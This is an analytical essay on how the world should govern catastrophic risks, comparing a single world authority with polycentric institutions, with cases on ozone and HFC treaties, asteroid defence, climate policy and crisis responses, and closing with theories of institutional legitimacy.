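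Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Econlib (2008) quotes this estimate and his warning that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for world government. He admits that the number involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually.

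History can't settle whether a single world authority would be safe, because every dictatorship on record has had neighbours. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, tentatively concludes from the historical record that dictatorships are not very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But the essay concedes that there is no good example of a large, modern democracy cut off from the outside world. Tokugawa Japan was isolated for over two centuries, but it was not a democracy and could not monitor everyone.

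A different answer to Caplan is that the lack of world government already kills people. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, thinks that weak global institutions do far more harm than the danger of a hypothetical tyranny. He points to mass killing in Darfur and to children who die for lack of sanitation that would cost about $2 billion. These are real failures, but rich countries could already pay for sanitation without a world government. His argument is stronger for problems that governments can't solve by spending more, such as keeping biological weapons out of every laboratory.

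### Exit and competition

A world government could do a great deal of damage without becoming a tyranny, and nobody could escape it by emigrating. Writing for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin defends people's ability to "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country. Voters have little reason to study the issues because one ballot almost never changes an election, while people who emigrate are certain to get a different government and so have good reason to choose carefully.

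Somin admits that a world government might make it easier to move, by abolishing the border controls that keep most would-be migrants at home. If it left schools, taxes and most other laws to its member countries, people could choose among more governments than they can now. They still couldn't escape the policies that the central body controlled, so the objection becomes stronger with every power that body acquires. Somin doubts that a constitution would stop it from acquiring more, since the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often in a crisis.

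Somin also argues that world government is unnecessary, because a few large powers can solve most global problems by agreement. That may be true of greenhouse gases, but the argument is much less reassuring for nuclear war, where the large powers are the danger. He replies that fear of retaliation has so far prevented nuclear war, and that this fear would disappear if one government owned all the weapons. A tyrannical world government could then destroy a rebellious city without risking an attack on itself.

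In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries that a world government could slowly decay. He points out that some systems improve with age and others get worse. Large computer programs become so tangled that they get harder and harder to change, until someone replaces them. Legal codes also grow more complicated, older firms grow more slowly, and industries dominated by a few companies innovate less. Competitors normally replace whatever has decayed, but a world government would have no competitors. Hanson doesn't claim to know that it would rot, and he asks whether a very simple system, with few connections between its parts, would avoid the problem.

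The comparison has limits, since Hanson notes that old firms seem no more likely to fail than young ones. A body that only inspected reactors would also have fewer parts that could become entangled than one that ran the world economy. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it, so that failing societies could copy successful ones.

Caplan's and Hanson's fears partly offset each other, because if world governments decay and collapse, world tyrannies probably do too. This is only partly reassuring, since a regime can become incompetent long before it loses power, and the collapse of a world government might destroy everyone's food supply and disease control.

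### Civil war, and Deudney's alternative

A reader of *Singleton* commented that a world government would turn conflicts between states into conflicts between groups within one state, rather than abolish them. Countries already have civil wars and terrorism, and a world government would rule a more varied population than any of them. Wendt says that violence would then count as crime rather than politics, and Hughes hopes to turn wars into police actions. But calling a war a crime or a police action does not make it smaller. The American Civil War, the bloodiest war the American states have fought, took place inside a federation.

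Jebari and Adler make a better reply, that rebellions and small wars are very unlikely to cause extinction because only a large exchange of the most destructive weapons could do that, and only great powers have enough of them. The danger of a civil war therefore depends on who would hold those weapons. In Wendt's decentralised world state, with national armies working under contract, a rebellious region might already have its own missiles. A world state that disarmed its regions would avoid this danger but would leave them no means of resisting a tyrant.

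Jebari and Adler summarise Deudney's proposal for avoiding both dangers. He accepts that nuclear weapons make it too risky to leave states unrestrained, but he doesn't want a world state to collect the weapons. States would instead take them out of readiness, keep their parts separate and slow down the procedures for using them. A common institution would manage these restraints, and nobody could use the weapons unless several separate authorities agreed. Deudney calls the design republican because its divided powers check one another, as they do in a republic's constitution. All states would depend on the institution for their security but would continue to exist alongside it.

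If it worked, a body that needed the consent of several authorities to act would control nuclear weapons without being a singleton. A would-be tyrant would have to capture every one of those authorities. If there were three, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured, there would be a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all three. In practice, a single crisis or political movement might lead to the capture of all of them at once, as fascism spread through several European countries in the same two decades.

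Enforcement is the harder problem. If a state secretly reassembled its weapons, the institution would need to act quickly, but the separate authorities that protect everyone from tyranny could block a response. Other states could threaten to rearm too, but that would restart the arms race. The design also suits weapons that inspectors can find and count, and would do little against a catastrophic weapon that individuals could make at home, which is the worst case in the vulnerable world hypothesis.

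### Comparing the odds

A calculation with invented probabilities helps to show how much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting. Suppose that dispersed power carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction per century, and that a central authority cuts this to 2 per cent but adds a 5 per cent risk of irreversible tyranny. The risks are independent and stay the same every century, and for now tyranny counts as equally bad as extinction.

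Suppose the risk of catastrophe per century is 10 per cent with dispersed power and 2 per cent with a single world authority, but the single authority adds a 5 per cent risk of tyranny per century. The chance of avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny for ten centuries is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, with dispersed power and (0.98 × 0.95)¹⁰, or 49 per cent, with a single authority. Under these assumptions, the single authority is safer only if the risk of tyranny per century, t, is below about 8.2 per cent, the value at which 0.98 × (1 − t) = 0.9.

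| Arrangement | Extinction risk per century | Tyranny risk per century | Chance of escaping both for ten centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed power | 10% | 0% | 35% |
| Central power | 2% | 5% | 49% |
| Central power, break-even | 2% | 8.2% | 35% |
| Central power | 2% | 10% | 28% |

A risk of 8.2 per cent per century is less than 0.09 per cent a year. Somin gives the example of a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance of dictatorship would be 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent he states, which is the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰). His yearly figure is invented, and not every dictatorship would be permanent. Still, on these assumptions, a world government would have to be much safer than the one in his example to be worth having.

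Caplan's 5 per cent isn't comparable to the 5 per cent in the table, although it looks far more favourable to central power. It covers a thousand years and includes the possibility that no world government ever forms. The risk of tyranny if one did form would be higher.

The timing of the risk also matters. If *Singleton* is right that regimes rarely get much worse after their first few generations, most of the risk would come early. If the risk of tyranny were 20 per cent in the first century and zero afterwards, central power would have a 65 per cent chance of avoiding both outcomes. If institutions rot, as Hanson fears, the risk might instead grow.

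The result changes again if tyranny is not as bad as extinction. Suppose a central authority carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction per century, whether or not it is tyrannical, and a 5 per cent risk of tyranny per century. After ten centuries, the chance is 18 per cent that humanity is extinct, 33 per cent that it is alive under a tyranny and 49 per cent that it is alive and free. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and tyranny as a loss of w, the average loss is 0.65 with dispersed power and 0.18 + 0.33w with central power.

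Central power is therefore better as long as tyranny is less than about 1.4 times as bad as extinction. At a 10 per cent risk of tyranny, that limit falls to about 0.88. If tyranny is only half as bad as extinction, central power is better even if tyranny is certain. Few people would accept certain tyranny on those terms, and the result follows mainly from the assumption that dispersed power will probably end in extinction within ten centuries. If dispersed power carried an extinction risk of only 3 per cent per century, and tyranny were again as bad as extinction, the break-even risk of tyranny would fall from 8.2 per cent to about 1 per cent.

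How bad a tyranny is depends partly on whether it ends. Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, calls a dystopia a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe if people can recover fully afterwards. If half of all world tyrannies were dark ages, and we ignored the harm these did, the break-even risk would double to about 16 per cent. But a tyranny that ends can still do great harm. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, as 80,000 Hours notes, and a world government that did the same would kill about 2 billion people.

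A weaker authority may also do better than a strong one. Suppose a body like Deudney's cut the risk of extinction only to 5 per cent per century, but carried a 1 per cent risk of irreversible tyranny per century. If tyranny is again treated as being as bad as extinction, the chance of avoiding both for ten centuries would be 54 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the stronger authority. The weaker authority would lose this advantage if the risk of extinction stayed above about 6 per cent per century.

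## Many overlapping institutions instead of one

A world authority is one answer to the danger that a single state will make a catastrophic mistake. Another is to leave governments and international bodies independent but connect them better. Researchers first argued for this second approach by studying American suburbs.

In the 1950s many scholars thought that American metropolitan areas were chaotic because so many separate governments ran each one. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disputed this in 1961. They called such an area polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They argued that the centres could work as a system if they took account of one another as competitors, made agreements, or had a central mechanism for resolving conflicts. Researchers would have to study each case to find out whether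 they did.

McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, calls a system fragmented if several semi-independent authorities have overlapping responsibilities. It becomes polycentric if they also adjust to one another, make new arrangements for shared problems, and produce a fairly predictable order that provides each public service at an efficient scale. This excludes both overlapping agencies that can't coordinate and strict hierarchies under a single authority. Because good results are part of the definition, it can't be used as evidence that polycentric systems work. A more neutral test is whether the authorities take account of one another and can settle their conflicts.

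Some of the best evidence comes from Vincent Ostrom's wife Elinor, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009. Her team compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. She recalls in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) that the team never found a large department that provided better direct services than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. Departments also rarely duplicated each other's services. She is best known for studying communities that share fisheries, forests or irrigation water. McGinnis reports in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* (2011) that many of these communities limit what each member takes, watch one another and punish cheats, and that some of their rules have lasted for centuries. Other communities failed and used up the resource.

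Suburbs and fishing villages are subject to a general system of rules that is much weaker between countries. An American town can take its neighbour to court, and the state legislature can change the powers of both, but a national government can often refuse to appear before an international court. Vincent Ostrom admitted in 1972 that the original article had seriously neglected the general system of rules on which a polycentric order depends.

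### When one failure is irreversible

Supporters of polycentric governance expect it to encourage experiments, use local knowledge, let members monitor one another, and provide a backup when one institution fails. McGinnis cites the political economist Paul Dragos Aligica, who thinks the ability to correct errors may be the most desirable trait of such systems. But people can correct an error only if they survive it and notice it in time.

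Experiments are safe when a failure stays local. If ten cities try different ways of reducing traffic, nine can copy the best, and a bad plan leaves one city with a few years of congestion. Ten laboratories could try different ways of making a virus more contagious, but a leak from any of them could harm every country. Governments can therefore let many institutions experiment with vaccines, flood defences and emergency plans, but they need common rules for experiments that could cause a catastrophe.

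Local knowledge is still valuable even when a failure would be irreversible. A nurse may notice an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases weeks before a ministry in the capital does. The nurse's knowledge helps other countries only if someone passes it on quickly, so countries need many observers and a fast network between them.

Monitoring works well in a fishery because each offence does little harm, so fishers can punish a neighbour for overfishing before the fish run out. Punishment after the first use of a nuclear weapon or an engineered virus comes too late, so monitors have to detect the preparations. States are also more likely to hide weapons work from one another than fishers are to hide a boat.

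Redundancy can reduce a risk or increase it. Suppose three independent networks look for asteroids and each misses a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time. All three will miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic leak. The chance of at least one leak is 9.6 per cent a year. So it makes sense to have several organisations that look for dangers or develop remedies, but not several that handle the most dangerous materials.

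### How ozone rules encouraged gases that warm the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs because they contain chlorine, which destroys ozone. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and work well in refrigerators and air conditioners. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, long the usual gas in car air conditioning, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

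In 1997 governments included HFCs among the six kinds of greenhouse gas that the Kyoto Protocol covers. The ozone treaty was now encouraging the use of gases that the climate treaty was meant to limit, and no institution had the authority to make either treaty's members change course. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses HFCs as one of its main examples of what can go wrong without central authority.

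The climate treaty in turn undermined the ozone treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Ostrom cites research by Michael Wara, who found that these credits made up almost 30 per cent of the market and could earn a factory nearly twice as much as the refrigerant. Some firms apparently produced HFC-23 mainly to be paid for destroying it. HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, so a climate programme was rewarding firms for making a substance that the ozone treaty was phasing out. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

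In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the ozone treaty should limit HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. China and India objected that HFCs don't harm ozone and belonged under the climate treaties, which placed more of the burden on rich countries. The disagreement lasted for years. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on reducing HFCs, and in 2015 the ozone treaty's members agreed in Dubai to negotiate an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. (Cihon and colleagues date the amendment to 2015.)

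Under the Kigali Amendment, most rich countries began to cut their use of HFCs in 2019 and must reduce it by 85 per cent by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to stop increasing their use in 2024, while India and several other hot countries have until 2028. When the amendment was adopted, scientists estimated that it could prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

The ozone treaty helped the climate even during the 29 years before the amendment, because CFCs are stronger greenhouse gases than the HFCs that replaced them. A tonne of CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant in cars, causes roughly seven or eight times as much warming as a tonne of HFC-134a. A body responsible for both problems might still have steered manufacturers towards less harmful chemicals sooner. But governments eventually dealt with HFCs without creating one, by bringing them under the ozone treaty, which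 already had a fund for poorer countries and a record of phasing out industrial chemicals.

### Lessons from trade, environmental and arms treaties

Cihon and colleagues weighed six considerations for and against putting an issue under one global body. They wrote about AI but drew their evidence from older treaties and organisations.

Political power favours centralisation, in their view. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made a few principles the basis of world trade, such as the rule that a member must treat all other members equally. Its influence spread beyond trade. Negotiators of environmental treaties became so afraid of conflicting with WTO rules that they avoided trade measures or even discussing them. This shows that the WTO was powerful, but it is a weak argument for centralisation, because a strong body with a narrow purpose can make other problems harder to solve. Trade restrictions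 may have been one of the ozone treaty's most effective tools.

The WTO's power also depended on its members. Since December 2019 its Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Cihon and colleagues themselves suggest that the power of the WTO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank may simply have been American power. If so, another central body would not have that power without the support of the strongest states.

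The burden of taking part in many institutions is a second argument for centralisation. Hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings, reports and secretariats, which lawyers call "treaty congestion". A large foreign ministry can cope with this much more easily than a small island state. But McGinnis points out in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* that getting an existing body's attention is also a burden, and tends to be an especially heavy one in large jurisdictions. A small state might spend less on travel under a central body but still have its problem placed low on a long agenda.

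The slowness and brittleness of a single global institution are reasons to have many. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, or about 3.3 percentage points a month. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut, or about 0.4 points a month. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, since the later round also dealt with difficult new subjects such as services and intellectual property. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force, which would be far too slow for a danger that develops in months.

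Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a central body may be unable to adapt, or that a special interest may capture it. They mention claims that companies had undue influence over WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's trouble reforming its procedures in the 1990s. It is unclear whether one central body is easier to capture than many separate ones. Influencing one body may cost lobbyists less than influencing twenty, but large companies and powerful states can afford to send people to all twenty, while their opponents often can't.

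Dispersed systems also get stuck. When a system has many points at which someone can block a change, it tends to change only in small steps, which McGinnis calls incremental bias. His example is American health care. Many early supporters of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, hoped to extend it to everyone. But Medicare proved unexpectedly expensive, which created strong opposition to expanding it, and other groups that already had cover were reluctant to risk a larger reform. A risk managed by a hundred small programmes could end up in the same position, with each programme's members defending what they have.

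Cihon and colleagues' fourth consideration is that stricter rules usually attract fewer members, which they call the dilemma of breadth and depth. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement wanted the United States to join without needing the Senate's approval, so they let countries set their own targets and included few legal obligations. These weaker rules applied to every member. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A smaller group could have adopted stricter rules, but they would not have covered the United States, the world's second-largest emitter.

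Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the answer one wants. Developing countries tried to address intellectual property in trade through UNCTAD, a UN trade conference. Rich countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite developing countries' protests. Powerful states are usually better at forum shopping, but campaigners have used it too. When landmine talks in an established arms forum made too little progress, campaigners and a group of sympathetic states negotiated a ban elsewhere, which became the Ottawa Treaty of 1997.

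More than 160 states joined the Ottawa Treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A mine ban without the major powers could still save many people, because each mine that a member destroys or doesn't lay is one fewer that could hurt someone. A ban on starting a nuclear war would achieve much less without those powers. Moving to a friendlier forum is therefore most useful when partial membership gives partial protection.

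Finally, a central body can prevent contradictory rules, but independent bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves. For instance, members of the UN climate convention have often asked other organisations to reduce emissions in their own fields. Trade agreements gradually came together in the WTO, but this took almost half a century after the first general agreement of 1947. Coordination on HFCs was also slow but successful.

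Cihon and colleagues found that two considerations favour a central body, two favour dispersion, and two depend on the design. Counting the considerations on each side can't settle the question, because each matters more for some risks than for others. They also support each consideration with only a few cases, chosen as illustrations, and some of the differences between cases must come from the problems rather than the institutions. Their most useful warning is that a badly designed central body may be "a fate worse than fragmentation", since it can block better efforts without solving anything itself.

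### Asteroid defence

In February 2013 an asteroid exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. Later that year the UN General Assembly welcomed plans for two new groups, neither of which can give its members orders. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories and space agencies that track asteroids, calculate their orbits and warn governments. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, space agencies plan together how they might deflect an asteroid.

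The members agreed in advance when to act. The warning network notifies governments if an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The mission group begins planning if an object more than about 50 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years.

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers first estimated its width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to devastate a city but much too small to cause a global catastrophe. In late January 2025 they estimated a chance of more than 1 per cent that it would hit the Earth in December 2032, and the network issued a warning. The mission group discussed the asteroid in Vienna soon afterwards but did not yet recommend a mission. On 18 February NASA's estimate reached 3.1 per cent, the highest ever for an object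 of that size. Less than a week later, new observations had reduced it to about 0.004 per cent.

The rise was a normal result of better observations. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line one million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of it. The chance of an impact is 1.3 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. Further observations will usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance then falls almost to zero. Because the network published its estimates as they changed, governments could see this happen and did not have to rely on one agency's word.

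NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian service separately calculate the chance of an asteroid impact and compare their results. This redundancy doesn't extend to the whole system, because all three depend on observations that pass through the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which NASA funds. NASA also pays for the surveys that discover more than nine-tenths of near-Earth asteroids. In 2022 it became the first agency to deliberately change an asteroid's orbit, by crashing a spacecraft into it. A funding cut by the US Congress could do more damage than the departure of many smaller members.

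The system has never had to decide whether to deflect an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. A push that was too weak would move the impact instead of preventing it. For 2024 YR4, the possible impact points lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. A failed American mission might have moved the impact from Colombia to Nigeria. The mission group can recommend a plan, but it has no power to decide which country should accept such a risk. Asteroid defence has worked well so far partly because everyone wants to know where an asteroid is going, and no country has yet had to accept a loss.

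### Many climate policies and their effect on emissions

Ostrom thought governments and citizens should not wait for a global climate treaty. Many ways of cutting emissions also have local benefits, such as lower heating bills or cleaner air, so people have a reason to adopt them whatever other countries do. She listed many such efforts, including a pledge by the mayors of 1,026 American cities to cut emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

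Pledges to cut emissions may not be kept, and some of her evidence for actual cuts is weak. She credited the EU's carbon market with a substantial fall in emissions and cited official figures that put carbon dioxide emissions in 2005 at 2 per cent below their 1990 level. But the market only opened in 2005, so it can't have caused most of that fall.

Later studies compared emissions with estimates of what they would have been without a carbon market. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the EU's carbon market prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the total, even though permits were cheap. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff studied the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States. They concluded in 2015 that emissions there would have been 24 per cent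 higher without it, equivalent to a cut of 19 per cent.

Both results support the view that governments can reduce emissions without a global authority. These markets are dispersed globally but centralised for the firms inside them, which the EU and the American states could fine for breaking the rules. Neither result is therefore much evidence for purely voluntary action.

The evidence on cities is less encouraging. Adam Millard-Ball found in 2012 that Californian cities with climate plans had more green buildings and spent more on walking and cycling than other cities, but he found little sign that the plans were the cause. Cities whose residents cared about the environment were more likely both to write a plan and to do these things anyway. Angel Hsu and colleagues found in 2020 that about 60 per cent of 1,066 European cities were on track to meet their targets for that year, but a city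 can meet a modest target without changing much.

Cutting emissions in one place can also move them elsewhere, which economists call leakage. When a carbon price makes electricity from coal more expensive in one state, power stations across the border may produce more. Fell and Maniloff found in 2018 that this had happened around the north-eastern states. Much of the extra electricity came from gas, which emits less than coal, so the leakage probably did not cancel the whole benefit. Ostrom recognised the problem of leakage, along with free riding and poor checks on carbon credits. She cited a review of 93 randomly chosen Clean Development Mechanism projects, which found that most of the consultants who approved the credits lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case.

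The total effect is still small compared with the problem. Bayer and Aklin attribute a cut of 1.2 billion tonnes over nine years to the EU's market, which averages about 0.4 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels each year. Those emissions rose from roughly 33 billion tonnes in 2010 to 38 billion in 2025, fifteen years after Ostrom wrote that local efforts were "slowly cumulating". Emissions would probably have risen faster without these policies, and nobody knows whether a stronger global treaty would have done better.

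### The financial crisis and COVID-19

During a crisis, independent institutions may have to work together within days, while each government is under pressure to look after itself. In *Building Resilient Global Governance for an Era of Recurring Crises*, a UN University policy brief from October 2026, Benjamin Faude and Kenneth Abbott argue that resilience depends less on the strength of any one institution than on how varied and well connected the institutions are. They study hybrid institutional complexes, which are mixtures of formal and informal bodies that can include states, companies and private groups. *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* describes these as the usual arrangement in world politics. A regime complex, in the narrower sense, contains only formal institutions between states.

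Earlier in the year, Faude and Abbott's *Is global governance fit for crisis?* set out the argument in more detail. Formal organisations with binding rules are good at holding states to their promises, but they change slowly. Informal groups can act quickly and try new things, but they can't stop members from free-riding. A system therefore needs both, along with leaders who can combine existing institutions in new ways. Faude and Abbott call this bricolage, French for tinkering.

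During the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF provided emergency loans and the WTO discouraged governments from raising trade barriers. Leaders of the G20 countries turned their informal group into something like a crisis committee, and central banks lent one another currency. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the response seemed to confirm that these institutions were robust, although rivalry between the great powers was already returning.

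Far fewer binding rules applied during COVID-19. WHO coordinated the response but could not enforce anything. Several organisations quickly created COVAX, a programme to buy vaccines and share them fairly, but rich countries made their own deals with manufacturers. COVAX aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022.

Faude and Abbott attribute much of the difference to the balance between binding and flexible institutions. They may be right, but two crises aren't enough to tell, because governments' incentives also differed. When the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks in 2008, it also protected American banks from a collapse abroad. When vaccines were scarce, each dose a government sent abroad left one fewer for its own voters. Binding rules might have failed then too, unless someone could have enforced them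 against rich countries.

Dispersed systems can depend heavily on one member that is able and willing to do the expensive part. During the financial crisis, only the Federal Reserve could create unlimited dollars. Similarly, NASA provides most of the surveys that find asteroids.

### When many centres succeed

Many institutions can usually manage a risk together if the others can recover when one fails. Whether they can depends on the task as much as on the risk. For pandemics, governments could have many laboratories look for new diseases and develop vaccines, but allow only a few to do the most dangerous experiments, under rules that apply everywhere. A treaty on those experiments would not have to cover hospitals, vaccine factories or anything else that countries can safely run in their own way.

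The members also need the same information, early enough to act on it. Asteroid observers share their data because they gain nothing from secrecy. A country that reports a new disease may lose trade and tourists, so its neighbours can't rely on goodwill alone. Compensating it for those losses would make reporting easier, and independent laboratories could check its reports.

Voluntary cooperation is enough when each member benefits from doing its part. If members would gain by abandoning one another in an emergency, they need enforceable commitments in place beforehand. The group also needs a backup for any member that does most of the work. A second sky survey, based outside the United States, would protect asteroid defence better than adding a dozen members without telescopes.

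When institutions' rules conflict, the institutions need a place to settle the conflict and a deadline for doing so. Cihon and colleagues suggest regularly checking whether the rules of different bodies contradict one another, whether the bodies are working together, and whether anyone is filling the gaps. Researchers could do this by surveying experts and using software to compare official texts. Such a review could have identified the HFC conflict in 1997, when governments added the gases to the Kyoto Protocol, but it would not have made them resolve it. To do that, the reviewers would have needed the right to put the conflict on the agenda of both treaties and require a vote by a fixed date.

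## What gives an institution legitimate authority

A deadline for a vote can settle a conflict between two treaties only if the losing side accepts the result. That side may accept it out of fear or because the result happens to suit it, but an institution that depends on fear needs much more force than one whose members think it has the right to decide.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Many Europeans once believed that God had chosen their kings, but this belief didn't give the kings a right to rule. Conversely, Nigeria's 2004 polio campaign had the national government's backing and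 would have protected children, but leaders in Kano thought it was poisoning them.

Legitimacy also differs from legality. The Security Council never authorised NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and an independent international commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Conversely, an arrangement can be legal without being legitimate, such as a valid extradition treaty that two dictatorships use to hand over each other's critics.

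An institution can have the power to rule without having the right to. German occupiers ran Norway from 1940 to 1945 while its government was in exile in London, but hardly anyone outside the Axis thought the Germans were entitled to rule.

Justice is harder to separate from legitimacy. An elected parliament can pass an unfair tax without losing its right to govern, so a legitimate institution can be unjust. Philosophers disagree about whether a just institution can be illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls thought just institutions are always legitimate, while Philip Pettit thinks legitimacy depends on how a government imposes its order. On Pettit's view, a foreign army that imposed fair laws on a country could still be illegitimate.

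Buchanan and Keohane set the standard for legitimacy lower than the standard for justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if everyone supported only institutions they considered fully just, few institutions would get enough support to work. Without working institutions, making the world more just would also be harder. A legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow a rule because the institution made it, whether or not they like the rule. Club members, for example, have this kind of reason if they agreed to follow the club's rules when they joined.

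### An order to close a laboratory

An international biosafety agency might be given the power to order a country to close a laboratory if an accident there could start a pandemic. It might then order a government to close one that makes bird flu viruses more contagious, even though the government's own scientists think the laboratory is safe and hope its work will lead to a vaccine. Philosophers give several accounts of when the government would have a duty to obey.

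Under international law, an agency's authority over a country depends mainly on whether the country consented. States must keep the treaties they sign, so the agency's members must obey any order within its powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* describes two kinds of rule that bind states without a treaty: customs that states accept as law, and bans on extreme wrongs such as genocide. Neither would let the agency close a laboratory in a country that never joined. But consent can be very general. Every UN member has accepted the UN Charter, so the Security Council could probably order the closure if it judged the laboratory a threat to peace and no permanent member vetoed the order.

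Requiring states' consent gives weak states some protection against strong ones. States are also more responsive to ordinary people than any other institution in international politics, though many are not very responsive. But Buchanan and Keohane argue that consent isn't enough. A dictator who has no right to rule can't pass that right to an agency. A small democracy may join only because staying out would harm it too much, as they think many WTO members did. Even when a democracy joins freely, its voters have very little control over what an official decides about one laboratory ten years later.

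Buchanan and Keohane also don't think that every state's consent should be necessary, because then any tyranny could prevent the agency from having authority. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a compromise, in which an institution is legitimate to the extent that representative states agreed to it after fair negotiations and it doesn't systematically undermine basic human interests. States should respect a refusal that comes from reasonable disagreement, but they need not respect an unreasonable one. For example, it would be reasonable for a government to stay out because its scientists had good evidence that its laboratories were safe, but not because most of the victims would be foreigners. However, somebody has to decide whether a refusal is reasonable, and a government that never accepted the agency is unlikely to accept its opinion on this.

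Some political theorists would rather base the agency's authority on global democracy. They argue that everyone should have an equal say because a leaked virus could kill people anywhere. A standard objection to global democracy is that countries have very different stakes in most decisions. This objection is weaker for a pandemic than for trade, although the country with the laboratory would bear most of the cost of closing it. A more serious objection is that the world lacks the conditions that democracy needs. There are no global parties and no shared public debate, and billions of people live without a free press. Votes cast by undemocratic governments would not represent their citizens.

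Under the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is justified if the people it directs would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. These include moral reasons, so a government has a reason not to endanger foreigners even if it would rather ignore their safety. Raz adds that people should treat a legitimate order as replacing most of the reasons it is based on, rather than weigh it alongside them.

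A calculation shows why this might make sense. Suppose the agency judges correctly whether a laboratory is too dangerous 90 per cent of the time, the government does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In every 100 cases, they will disagree in 34 on average, and the agency will be right in 27 of those, or about 79 per cent. A government that always obeyed the agency would be right 90 per cent of the time, whereas one that obeyed only when it agreed would be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as without the agency.

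Raz limits this argument to matters where it is more important to decide correctly than to decide for oneself. Laboratory safety seems to be such a matter, since a mistake could kill people who had no part in the decision. But serious leaks are rare, so a government may have almost no record by which to judge the agency. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to tell whether Raz also requires people to have a reliable belief that the authority meets his conditions. If he does, a new agency with excellent judgement might have no authority until it could prove that its judgement was good.

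Raz acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority* that many people found his account implausible and that it may look too thin. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that good results can't fully explain why people should obey democratic decisions. In the laboratory case, if a self-appointed group of virologists had judgement as good as that of an agency most countries had voted to create, and governments were as ready to follow it, Raz's account seems to give the two equal authority, though most people would think the vote made some difference.

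### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane combine parts of these accounts into a standard for existing global institutions, most of which can't use force. They offer this standard only "for the time being". The table applies their criteria to the biosafety agency.

| Criterion | What it requires | A test for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Continuing support from democracies that respect rights | Do these countries renew the treaty? |
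| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violations of the least controversial human rights | Do inspectors respect the basic rights of scientists and people living nearby? |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible and acceptable alternative would do much better | Does it prevent more accidents than national inspectors would? |
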